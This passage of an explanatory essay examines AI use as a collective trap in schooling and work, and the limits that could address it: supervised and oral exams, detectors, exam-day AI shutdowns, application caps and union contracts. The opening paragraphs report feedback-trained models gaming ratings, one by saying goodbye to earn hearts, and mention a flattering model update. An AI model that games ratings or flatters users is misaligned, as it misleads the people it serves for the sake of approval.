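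Training can also go wrong when a model learns to earn a reaction without pleasing people more. When Han and colleagues trained a model heavily to earn heart reactions, people gave it 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also began to say goodbye for no reason, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Nie and colleagues had a similar setback with the twelfth version of their model. On prompts from real users, their scoring system rated its answers higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, an unusually high figure, yet active users used it slightly less.

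Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message written by AI and regretting it. Ratings were above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because those people had not noticed the problem, and a rating can't reflect regret that a person doesn't yet feel.

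Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers of this kind, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common the harmful ones were. So ratings don't inevitably make a model more harmful, but this preference model did little to prevent harm. The researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

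People can also misjudge how much AI helps them at work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in a 2025 trial that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. The programmers believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). In a follow-up with newer tools, METR estimated that ten returning programmers were 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones were 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

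A preference-learning system would treat those refusals as strong evidence that AI helps. They may well be, since the tools have improved a lot, but the programmers in the first trial would also have said AI was saving them time. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier mistake.

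That suggests information can correct individual errors. After the failed update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to expert testers and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which may also help. Testers can recognise flattery by reading a conversation, but they can't see the effects on people outside it, such as the classmates who rank lower because an assistant wrote another student an excellent essay.

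### Better questions and better experiments

To detect a collective trap, companies could record why people use a tool. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest surveys that separate the ways other people's choices affect a person. For example, a chatbot could occasionally ask students how much of the benefit of using AI would disappear if all their classmates used it too. Their answers would give an estimate of p, which their choices don't reveal. In the two classes with a gain of 1 + 2s, b equals 1 − p. If students estimate p at 4, give or take 2, then b is between −5 and −1, and universal use is bad for them. If they estimate it at 1.5, give or take 2, b could be positive or negative.

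However, people do not always know why they use AI. A student may say it is because of a heavy workload, without realizing that the workload has grown only because classmates use AI. Companies also have little commercial reason to ask users why they use it, because a reluctant subscriber pays as much as a happy one.

Researchers could instead ask about options for the whole group, as Bursztyn and colleagues did when they asked parents about a ban. One such question would distinguish the strong-lead class from the useful-tool class, even though their everyday choices are identical. If students had to choose between everyone in their class using AI and nobody using it, then under the standard choice model about 5% of the strong-lead class would choose universal use, compared with 73% of the useful-tool class.

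The answers are limited by how well people can imagine a situation they may never have experienced. A student who wrongly believes that AI harms learning would vote against it, and one who dislikes its electricity use might vote against it in any class. The group also has to include everyone affected. A vote on AI in customer service training, for example, would leave out the customers if only the students took part.

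Counting votes also ignores how much people care. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the probabilities with which people prefer one option to another cannot reliably identify the best option overall, even when there are only two. The exception is when those probabilities rise linearly with the difference in value, which they do not in the standard model. Suppose universal AI use is worth 1 to three-quarters of a class and −10 to the rest. In the standard model, about 55% of the class would vote for it, although it would leave students 1.75 worse off on average. Asking people to put a price on each option, as in the social media experiment, would reveal more about how strong their preferences are, though richer people can afford to name higher prices.

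Experiments that vary whole groups' access to AI could replace some of this guesswork if researchers measure how people fare as well as what they choose. Researchers could give AI to every student in some courses, half the students in others and nobody in the rest. In the model, comparing full-access courses with no-access courses would give b directly, which is −3 in the strong-lead class and +1 in the useful-tool class. The half-access courses would show how abstainers fare when some of their classmates use AI.

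Such experiments need many groups, because students in the same course share an instructor and influence one another. Suppose 1,000 students are in courses of 25, and a tenth of the variation in their results comes from differences between courses. By the usual formula, the 1,000 students provide as much information as about 290 unrelated students. Students without access could also switch to another company's chatbot, and those who value AI most might refuse to take part, as METR's programmers did.

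Companies could also check feedback against later outcomes. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab took a step toward this when they combined records of ChatGPT use with their four-week trial of its effects on loneliness. A company could ask people months later whether they were glad they had followed an answer, and give their response more weight than their original thumbs-up.

But a poor exam result in June is hard to trace to one of the hundreds of answers a student has received since January, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The choice of outcome also matters, because grades and salaries can reward a lead over other people, and training an AI to raise them could deepen a rat race. An unaided writing test marked against a fixed standard would be a better measure, because one student's high score does not lower anyone else's. The company would also need results from students who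 do not use its product.

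## How schools, employers and AI companies can agree on limits

Only some kinds of trap require an enforced limit on AI use. The weak-lead class can escape if enough students stop using AI at the same time, but the strong-lead class needs an enforced rule.

In the Wait Until 8th campaign, American parents pledge not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only once ten families from the same grade have signed. An instructor could collect similar pledges not to draft essays with AI that take effect only if four in five students sign. That should be enough in the weak-lead class, where the tipping point is three in four, but in the strong-lead class students would soon break their pledges.

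Enforcement is easier before AI use has spread. Suppose the penalty for a student caught using AI in the strong-lead class is 10. If nobody else uses AI, a student gains 1 by using it, so a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter them. If everybody uses it, a student who stops loses 3, so the chance of being caught has to be 30%.

Universities probably catch far fewer than that. *The Death of the University Degree* (Hendrick, 2026) cites an investigation by *The Times* into the Russell Group, 24 leading British universities with more than 400,000 undergraduates. These universities disciplined more than 2,000 undergraduates for AI misuse in one academic year, up from about 700 the year before. In a large American survey, 9% of respondents admitted to cheating with AI. If the same share of Russell Group undergraduates misused it, their universities disciplined only about one in 20 of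 those who did.

### Moving marks into supervised exams

Instructors can avoid having to catch students using AI by giving fewer marks for take-home work. Suppose AI helps only with take-home work, and both the early user's lead and the non-user's disadvantage shrink in proportion to its share of the grade. The strong-lead class then changes as follows.

| Take-home share of the grade | Gain from using AI if nobody else does | Gain from using AI if everybody else does | What the class needs |
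|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1 | +3 | An enforced rule |
| 60% | −0.6 | +0.6 | Enough students stopping together |
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.6 | Nothing more |

With these invented numbers, the class no longer needs an enforced rule once the take-home share falls below 75% of the grade, and once it falls below 50%, abstaining is the better choice for everyone. An instructor could keep a lot of take-home work, but a small cut might achieve nothing. *To Police or to Guide* (2026), an interview study of computing instructors, found that some had moved only 10% of the grade to exams and others had moved all of it. One course also fails any student who scores 50% or less on the exams combined, however good their homework is.

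Several universities have gone back to supervised exams. Hendrick reports that Princeton let students sit exams unsupervised under an honour code for 133 years, until its faculty voted in May 2026 to require supervision. Individual instructors had already begun moving away from take-home finals, and the number scheduled at Princeton fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later, according to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026). The student newspaper Cherwell reports that Oxford's modern languages faculty voted for handwritten, closed-book finals from 2026, and that student representatives objected that this was unfair to people who had already started their degrees.

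Hendrick says that Glasgow also announced a return to in-person exams, but the university's own rules are less sweeping. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026) forbids AI in supervised assessments unless staff expressly allow it. In unsupervised work, students may generally use AI if they acknowledge it, though course coordinators can set limits. Life Sciences had earlier gone further, replacing open-book online exams with handwritten, closed-book ones for third- and fourth-year students. According to EdCentral, the students complained that they got only two months' notice.

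Regulators can push many institutions to change at once. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, drew on conversations with more than 300 students and staff for *Making AI work for students* (2026). It concluded that AI detectors are unreliable and that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. Universities that fail to assess students reliably could face sanctions, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). For younger students, the head of England's exam regulator promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in new qualifications, FE Week reports.

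Acting together matters because an instructor who is alone in requiring a supervised exam may lose students. When the economist Roberto Serrano announced a take-home midterm at Brown University in spring 2026, enrolment in the course reached 86, compared with about 30 in a typical year. Students may have had other reasons to join, but an instructor whose course depends on enrolment might hesitate to switch without the others.

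### What happened to marks

Serrano's students averaged 96 out of 100 on the midterm. Serrano then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The other 59 averaged 48.8 on the final.

Topaz and Bahl tested whether innocent explanations, such as nerves or a harder final, could account for the scores. If both exams had measured the same ability, the correlation between a student's two scores should have been roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. Either work that was not the students' own or a final that tested very different skills would explain this. Which of these happened, and whether any particular student cheated, cannot be determined from the scores.

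Brown's administrators wanted a separate report on each suspected student, which frustrated Serrano, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. Serrano instead voided the midterm and made the final count for 80% of the grade. This removed most of the reward for cheating without requiring proof of who had cheated, but some honest students lost a good mark.

*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a larger and longer Norwegian study, compared the grades of 1,066 students in a compulsory course on organisations and leadership. The exam was a take-home from 2021 to 2024 and a supervised, closed-book exam in 2025. The failure rate rose from 3–6% to 18.4%. There were fewer Bs and Cs, but the share of As hardly changed.

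The paper suggests that weaker students had come to depend on AI. However, the take-home exam also had few failures in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. Those students may have benefited from having their books and more time, and students in 2024 would have had the same advantages. To separate the effects, the university could give a randomly chosen half of the class a supervised exam with books and notes but no AI.

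Better evidence comes from courses whose format did not suddenly change. The Decoder describes a study of more than 500,000 grades at a large Texas university. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and programming. The rise was concentrated in courses where unsupervised homework counted heavily toward the grade.

Supervision seems to keep AI out of the test itself. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a study of records from the maths platform ALEKS, compared problems that are easy to give to a chatbot with problems that use graphs. The time students spent on the easy-to-give problems fell by 11.6% relative to the graph problems in unsupervised assessments, but did not fall detectably in supervised ones.

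None of these studies tested whether replacing coursework with an exam makes students learn more. Some instructors hope students will study harder, but those in the Chinese county outsourced their homework even though closed-book exams decided which schools they could enter. An exam is more likely to change how students work if they take practice versions early enough to notice what they haven't learned.

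A provost quoted in Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) objects that in-person exams test students' skills poorly. This is a good argument against using them for everything. A course could examine basic knowledge without AI and set a separate project with it, much as Glasgow's rules allow. Cost is harder to deal with. McVitty (*OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI in education*, 2026) points out that most English universities are trying to adapt without a roadmap or much money to invest.

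### Oral exams

In an oral exam, students can write an essay or program however they like, but they have to explain it. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, raises the possibility of asking students to modify their own homework on the spot. The teachers' most consistent objection was scale, since fifteen minutes each for 250 students takes more than 60 hours.

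*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that teaching assistants have given oral exams in courses with hundreds of students, and that students' stress fell after their first exam. But the time needed for examining still grows with class size, and examiners need a script to treat all students alike.

AI can run oral exams. *Explain Your Code* (2026) reports on one in which 247 students answered questions about programs they had submitted. Their oral scores correlated with their average grades, but the quality of their code did not, which suggests that the exam measured something the code no longer showed. Students were more willing to choose the AI exam after taking it a second time, though some may just have been pleased with their grade.

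Such exams are less secure when students take them at home. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) acknowledges that a second AI system could feed a student answers through a headset. It also points out that the agreement among its AI graders does not prove they were right. A university could run the exam in a supervised room, which would still take much less staff time than having people ask all the questions.

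### Bans and AI detectors

A ban does little about work that students do at home. New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023, but students could still use it on their own phones. The schools dropped the ban four months later.

Some students want a ban anyway. *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom* (Raphael, 2026) reports that about ten high school students in Long Beach, California, have asked their school district for an AI moratorium and a return to pen and paper where possible. One of them had used chatbots to keep up with a history course and got an A, then failed the supervised national exam. In their survey of a few dozen students, 91% had used AI to cheat or seen someone do so, though a few cheats could produce that figure if most students had seen them do it. The campaigners also worry about deepfakes, art and AI's use of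 resources, so competition with classmates who use AI is not their only reason for the request.

Requiring pen and paper in the classroom would at least be easy to enforce, and it would limit AI use without searching students' phones. The district could try it in some schools first and compare the results on unaided tests. When Raphael's article appeared in October 2026, the district had guidance on AI and a list of authorised tools, but no moratorium.

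Universities rarely ban AI outright. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents, nearly half of them British, and found that only four prohibited AI by default. Of the 23 that took a position on AI detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them.

AI detectors can be unfair to second-language writers. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. A 2026 comparison of four newer detectors found that false positives were rare, but its researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence. Even with a small error rate, a university that checks tens of thousands of essays could falsely accuse many students.

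Requiring students to declare their AI use is easier but does not seem to work well. Ansari cites a British business school where 74% of students did not fill in the compulsory declaration. Students who declare their AI use risk a lower mark or an accusation, while those who hide it usually risk nothing.

Unenforced bans also affect people unequally. In the Middlebury survey, Contractor and Reyes found that 19 percent of students did not understand the college's AI rules, and that a ban reduced women's intended use of AI more than men's. If women obey a ban more often and students who break it gain an advantage, the women will get lower grades for following it.

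### Switching off photo answers during China's entrance exam

AI companies can limit a tool for everyone at once. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen temporarily disabled picture recognition during China's national university entrance exam in June 2025, and that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi also suspended photo functions. A student who had smuggled in a phone could not photograph a question and get the answer from those apps.

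The companies did it again in 2026, when 12.9 million people registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). On the first morning, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters outside an exam centre in Shenzhen sent a photo of a practice paper to ByteDance's assistant, Doubao. It refused and replied that the function would return after each session. Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek also refused once the exam had begun.

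It is not clear how voluntary this was. The Shandong outlet Lightning News called it an industry consensus. But in late May, Doubao's customer service told Red Star News that photo answers would be off and that it had not yet received a notice, which suggests that the company expected one from outside. If the companies had been free to choose, each might have gained users by keeping photo answers on while its rivals turned them off. An official request would remove that temptation if all of them received it.

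Nobody seems to have measured whether the shutdown reduced cheating, and this would be hard to measure because exam halls already ban phones. The shutdown also does not stop a student from running a downloaded model on a device. CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026) reports that officials in several provinces inspected candidates' glasses in 2026. An expert quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) warned that banning AI glasses would not solve the problem of assessment.

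Switching off AI help during an exam causes little disruption because the exam takes only a few hours on known days. Other people can wait until the session ends to photograph a maths problem. The same method could not protect homework, because companies would have to switch off help every evening, including for students who were using it to learn.

### Age limits on AI companions

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, and limit them to two hours of it a day until then. The company had faced lawsuits from families and questions from regulators about the safety of its young users. It combined its own estimates of users' ages with outside verification tools. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos.

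The company did not introduce the rule to make it easier to find people to spend time with, and no one appears to have measured whether teenagers saw more of their friends afterwards. The rule also applied to only one company. If half of the affected teenagers in a school switched to another AI companion and used it as much as before, their friends would get at most half the benefit.

A law can cover rival companies too. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion services to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, and it lets people harmed by violations sue. The law applies to many more companies than Character.AI's rule but requires much less of them, since a teenager can dismiss the reminder and keep talking.

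A market-wide age limit would need reliable age checks, which can require adults to hand over identity documents. It would also take AI companions away from lonely teenagers who have nobody to see. There is very little evidence that one person's use of a companion leaves other people with less company, so the case for a limit currently depends mainly on the risks to the teenagers who use companions.

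### Caps on the number of applications

Some institutions limit how many applications a person can send instead of checking how they wrote them. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, announced that from that September it would accept no more than six grant applications per principal investigator per calendar year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round.

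The same notice said that NIH would not consider applications substantially developed by AI. That rule is much harder to enforce than one that only requires counting a researcher's applications, because NIH has to judge who wrote them. Universities face the same problems with essays.

A cap can save effort without changing anyone's chances. Suppose 500 equally good researchers compete for 100 grants. If each sends one application, each can expect 0.2 grants on average. If each sends two, the average is still 0.2 because there are still only 100 grants, but the researchers do twice the work and the reviewers have twice as much to read.

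NIH's cap of six applications a year probably does little to stop this ordinary kind of race, because few researchers were submitting more than that. It mainly protects reviewers from extreme cases. It may also hurt researchers who contribute to many teams, since an application with several principal investigators counts towards each one's limit.

In 2023, Amazon set an even looser limit of three new self-published books a day per person. Hardly any human author would reach it, and the number of new releases still tripled between 2022 and 2025.

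British university admissions show how a tighter cap can work. Applicants generally apply through one national service and can choose at most five courses. Job seekers have no equivalent service, so one employer's cap would not stop people from applying elsewhere. A marketplace such as Freelancer.com could cap each worker's applications across all the employers that use it. If workers there sent half as many applications, the average job would attract about 32, close to the 29 it attracted before ChatGPT.

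Capping applications would mean newcomers faced fewer rivals for each job, though they might object that they need more attempts because they have no reviews. The platform could test the effect by capping applications in only some job categories and comparing how often newcomers got hired with and without the cap.

### Agreements between unions and employers

Workers can negotiate together for limits that would be risky to demand alone. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, won an early set of AI rules in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under the contract, studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. AI-generated text did not count as literary material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers could still choose to use AI if the studio agreed.

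These rules protect writers better from pressure by studios than from competition with each other. A studio cannot fire a writer for refusing to use AI, but that writer may lose the next job to a colleague who works faster with it. The agreement also doesn't cover every production.

More recent agreements cover other kinds of work. In July 2025, after striking for nearly a year, video game performers ratified a contract that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, so companies cannot use the replicas to weaken it.

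A union contract gives workers a way to enforce limits on AI. In November 2025, an arbitrator found that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists. The contract required 60 days' notice of important new AI tools and human oversight of AI used in reporting, and Politico had introduced two AI products without meeting those terms. The case took more than a year, so the journalists had little protection in the meantime.

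None of these agreements directly covers who keeps the time that AI saves. For the support agents whose target might rise from 50 requests a week to 60, the most useful clause would fix the target for a period or tie any increase to higher pay. Customers would still benefit from faster answers. But a company with such a clause might have higher costs than its competitors, so the clause would be safest if it covered the whole industry.

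### Publishing true figures and supplying better tools

Dartmouth's proposal to tell students how many of their peers actually misuse AI needs no enforcement because it wouldn't impose any rules. But colleges first need figures that students can trust. Hendrick cites a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 American research universities, which used a version of the list experiment to protect respondents' privacy. Nine percent had used generative AI to cheat, including more than a quarter of those who used AI every day.

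The 9% figure supports the view that students overestimate how common cheating is, and it is well below the weak-lead class's tipping point of 25%. But the true rate may be above that point in a course full of daily users, so colleges should publish figures for particular courses where they can. No college seems to have tested whether publishing these figures changes what students do.

Schools can also offer a tool that helps students learn without doing the work for them. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish experiment largely avoided the harm that ordinary ChatGPT caused. But students with such a tutor may still be tempted to get a finished essay from another chatbot, so it would work best alongside exams that reward what they have learned. Students also have to know that the tool exists. At Middlebury, only about 10% knew of the premium AI resources that the college provided.

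Changing when students get access to AI may help. Hendrick describes an experiment by Wong and Qiu in which some students had to produce their own solutions before they could consult ChatGPT. On a later task without AI, these students did better than those who had used ChatGPT freely and those who had always worked alone. A school's AI tutor could ask for an attempt before helping, although a student could still paste in one written by another chatbot.

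### Students who depend on AI or struggle in exams

Limits can take away benefits. The Office for Students notes that AI may particularly help students who have a disability, are neurodivergent or have English as a second language. In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, and got more enjoyment from learning.

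Unlike a complete ban, a supervised exam preserves most of these benefits, because students can still use AI to prepare for it. This is a strong reason to limit AI in graded work and leave it available for study.

The exam itself can still be unfair. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that oral exams which reward fluent speech will penalise students who stammer. Examiners could mark only the content, or let a student type answers in the same supervised room. Students who need software to read or write could use an approved computer that blocks other AI tools. Some students with severe anxiety may need a different kind of assessment. Universities will have to pay for these arrangements.

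### Choosing a limit for each setting

Limits are easiest to enforce when they apply to something one institution already controls, such as an exam room or an application form. The table leaves out measures that depend mostly on trust.

| Setting | Limit that fits best | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Courses graded on take-home essays | Supervised or oral exams for a large part of the grade | Money, staff and fair arrangements for disabled students |
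| National exams | Supervision, with an AI shutdown as a backup | Nearly all major AI companies taking part |
| Grants and university places | A cap on applications | One institution receiving them all, and a cap low enough to matter |
| Jobs | Live tests or paid trials, with caps on large platforms | Affordable tests for applicants who reach the shortlist |
| Workplaces | Contracts that fix targets or share the gains | A union or regulator able to enforce them |
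| Teenagers' use of AI companions | An age limit that covers every company, if the evidence justifies it | Reliable age checks and human company for those who lose access |

A coordinated pledge or a published figure takes so little effort that a school could try it before changing its exams. If students stop using AI to draft essays and do not start again, the school may not need anything stricter. If they soon return to using AI, the pledge has probably failed because students gain by breaking it, and the school should move more of the marks into supervised work.
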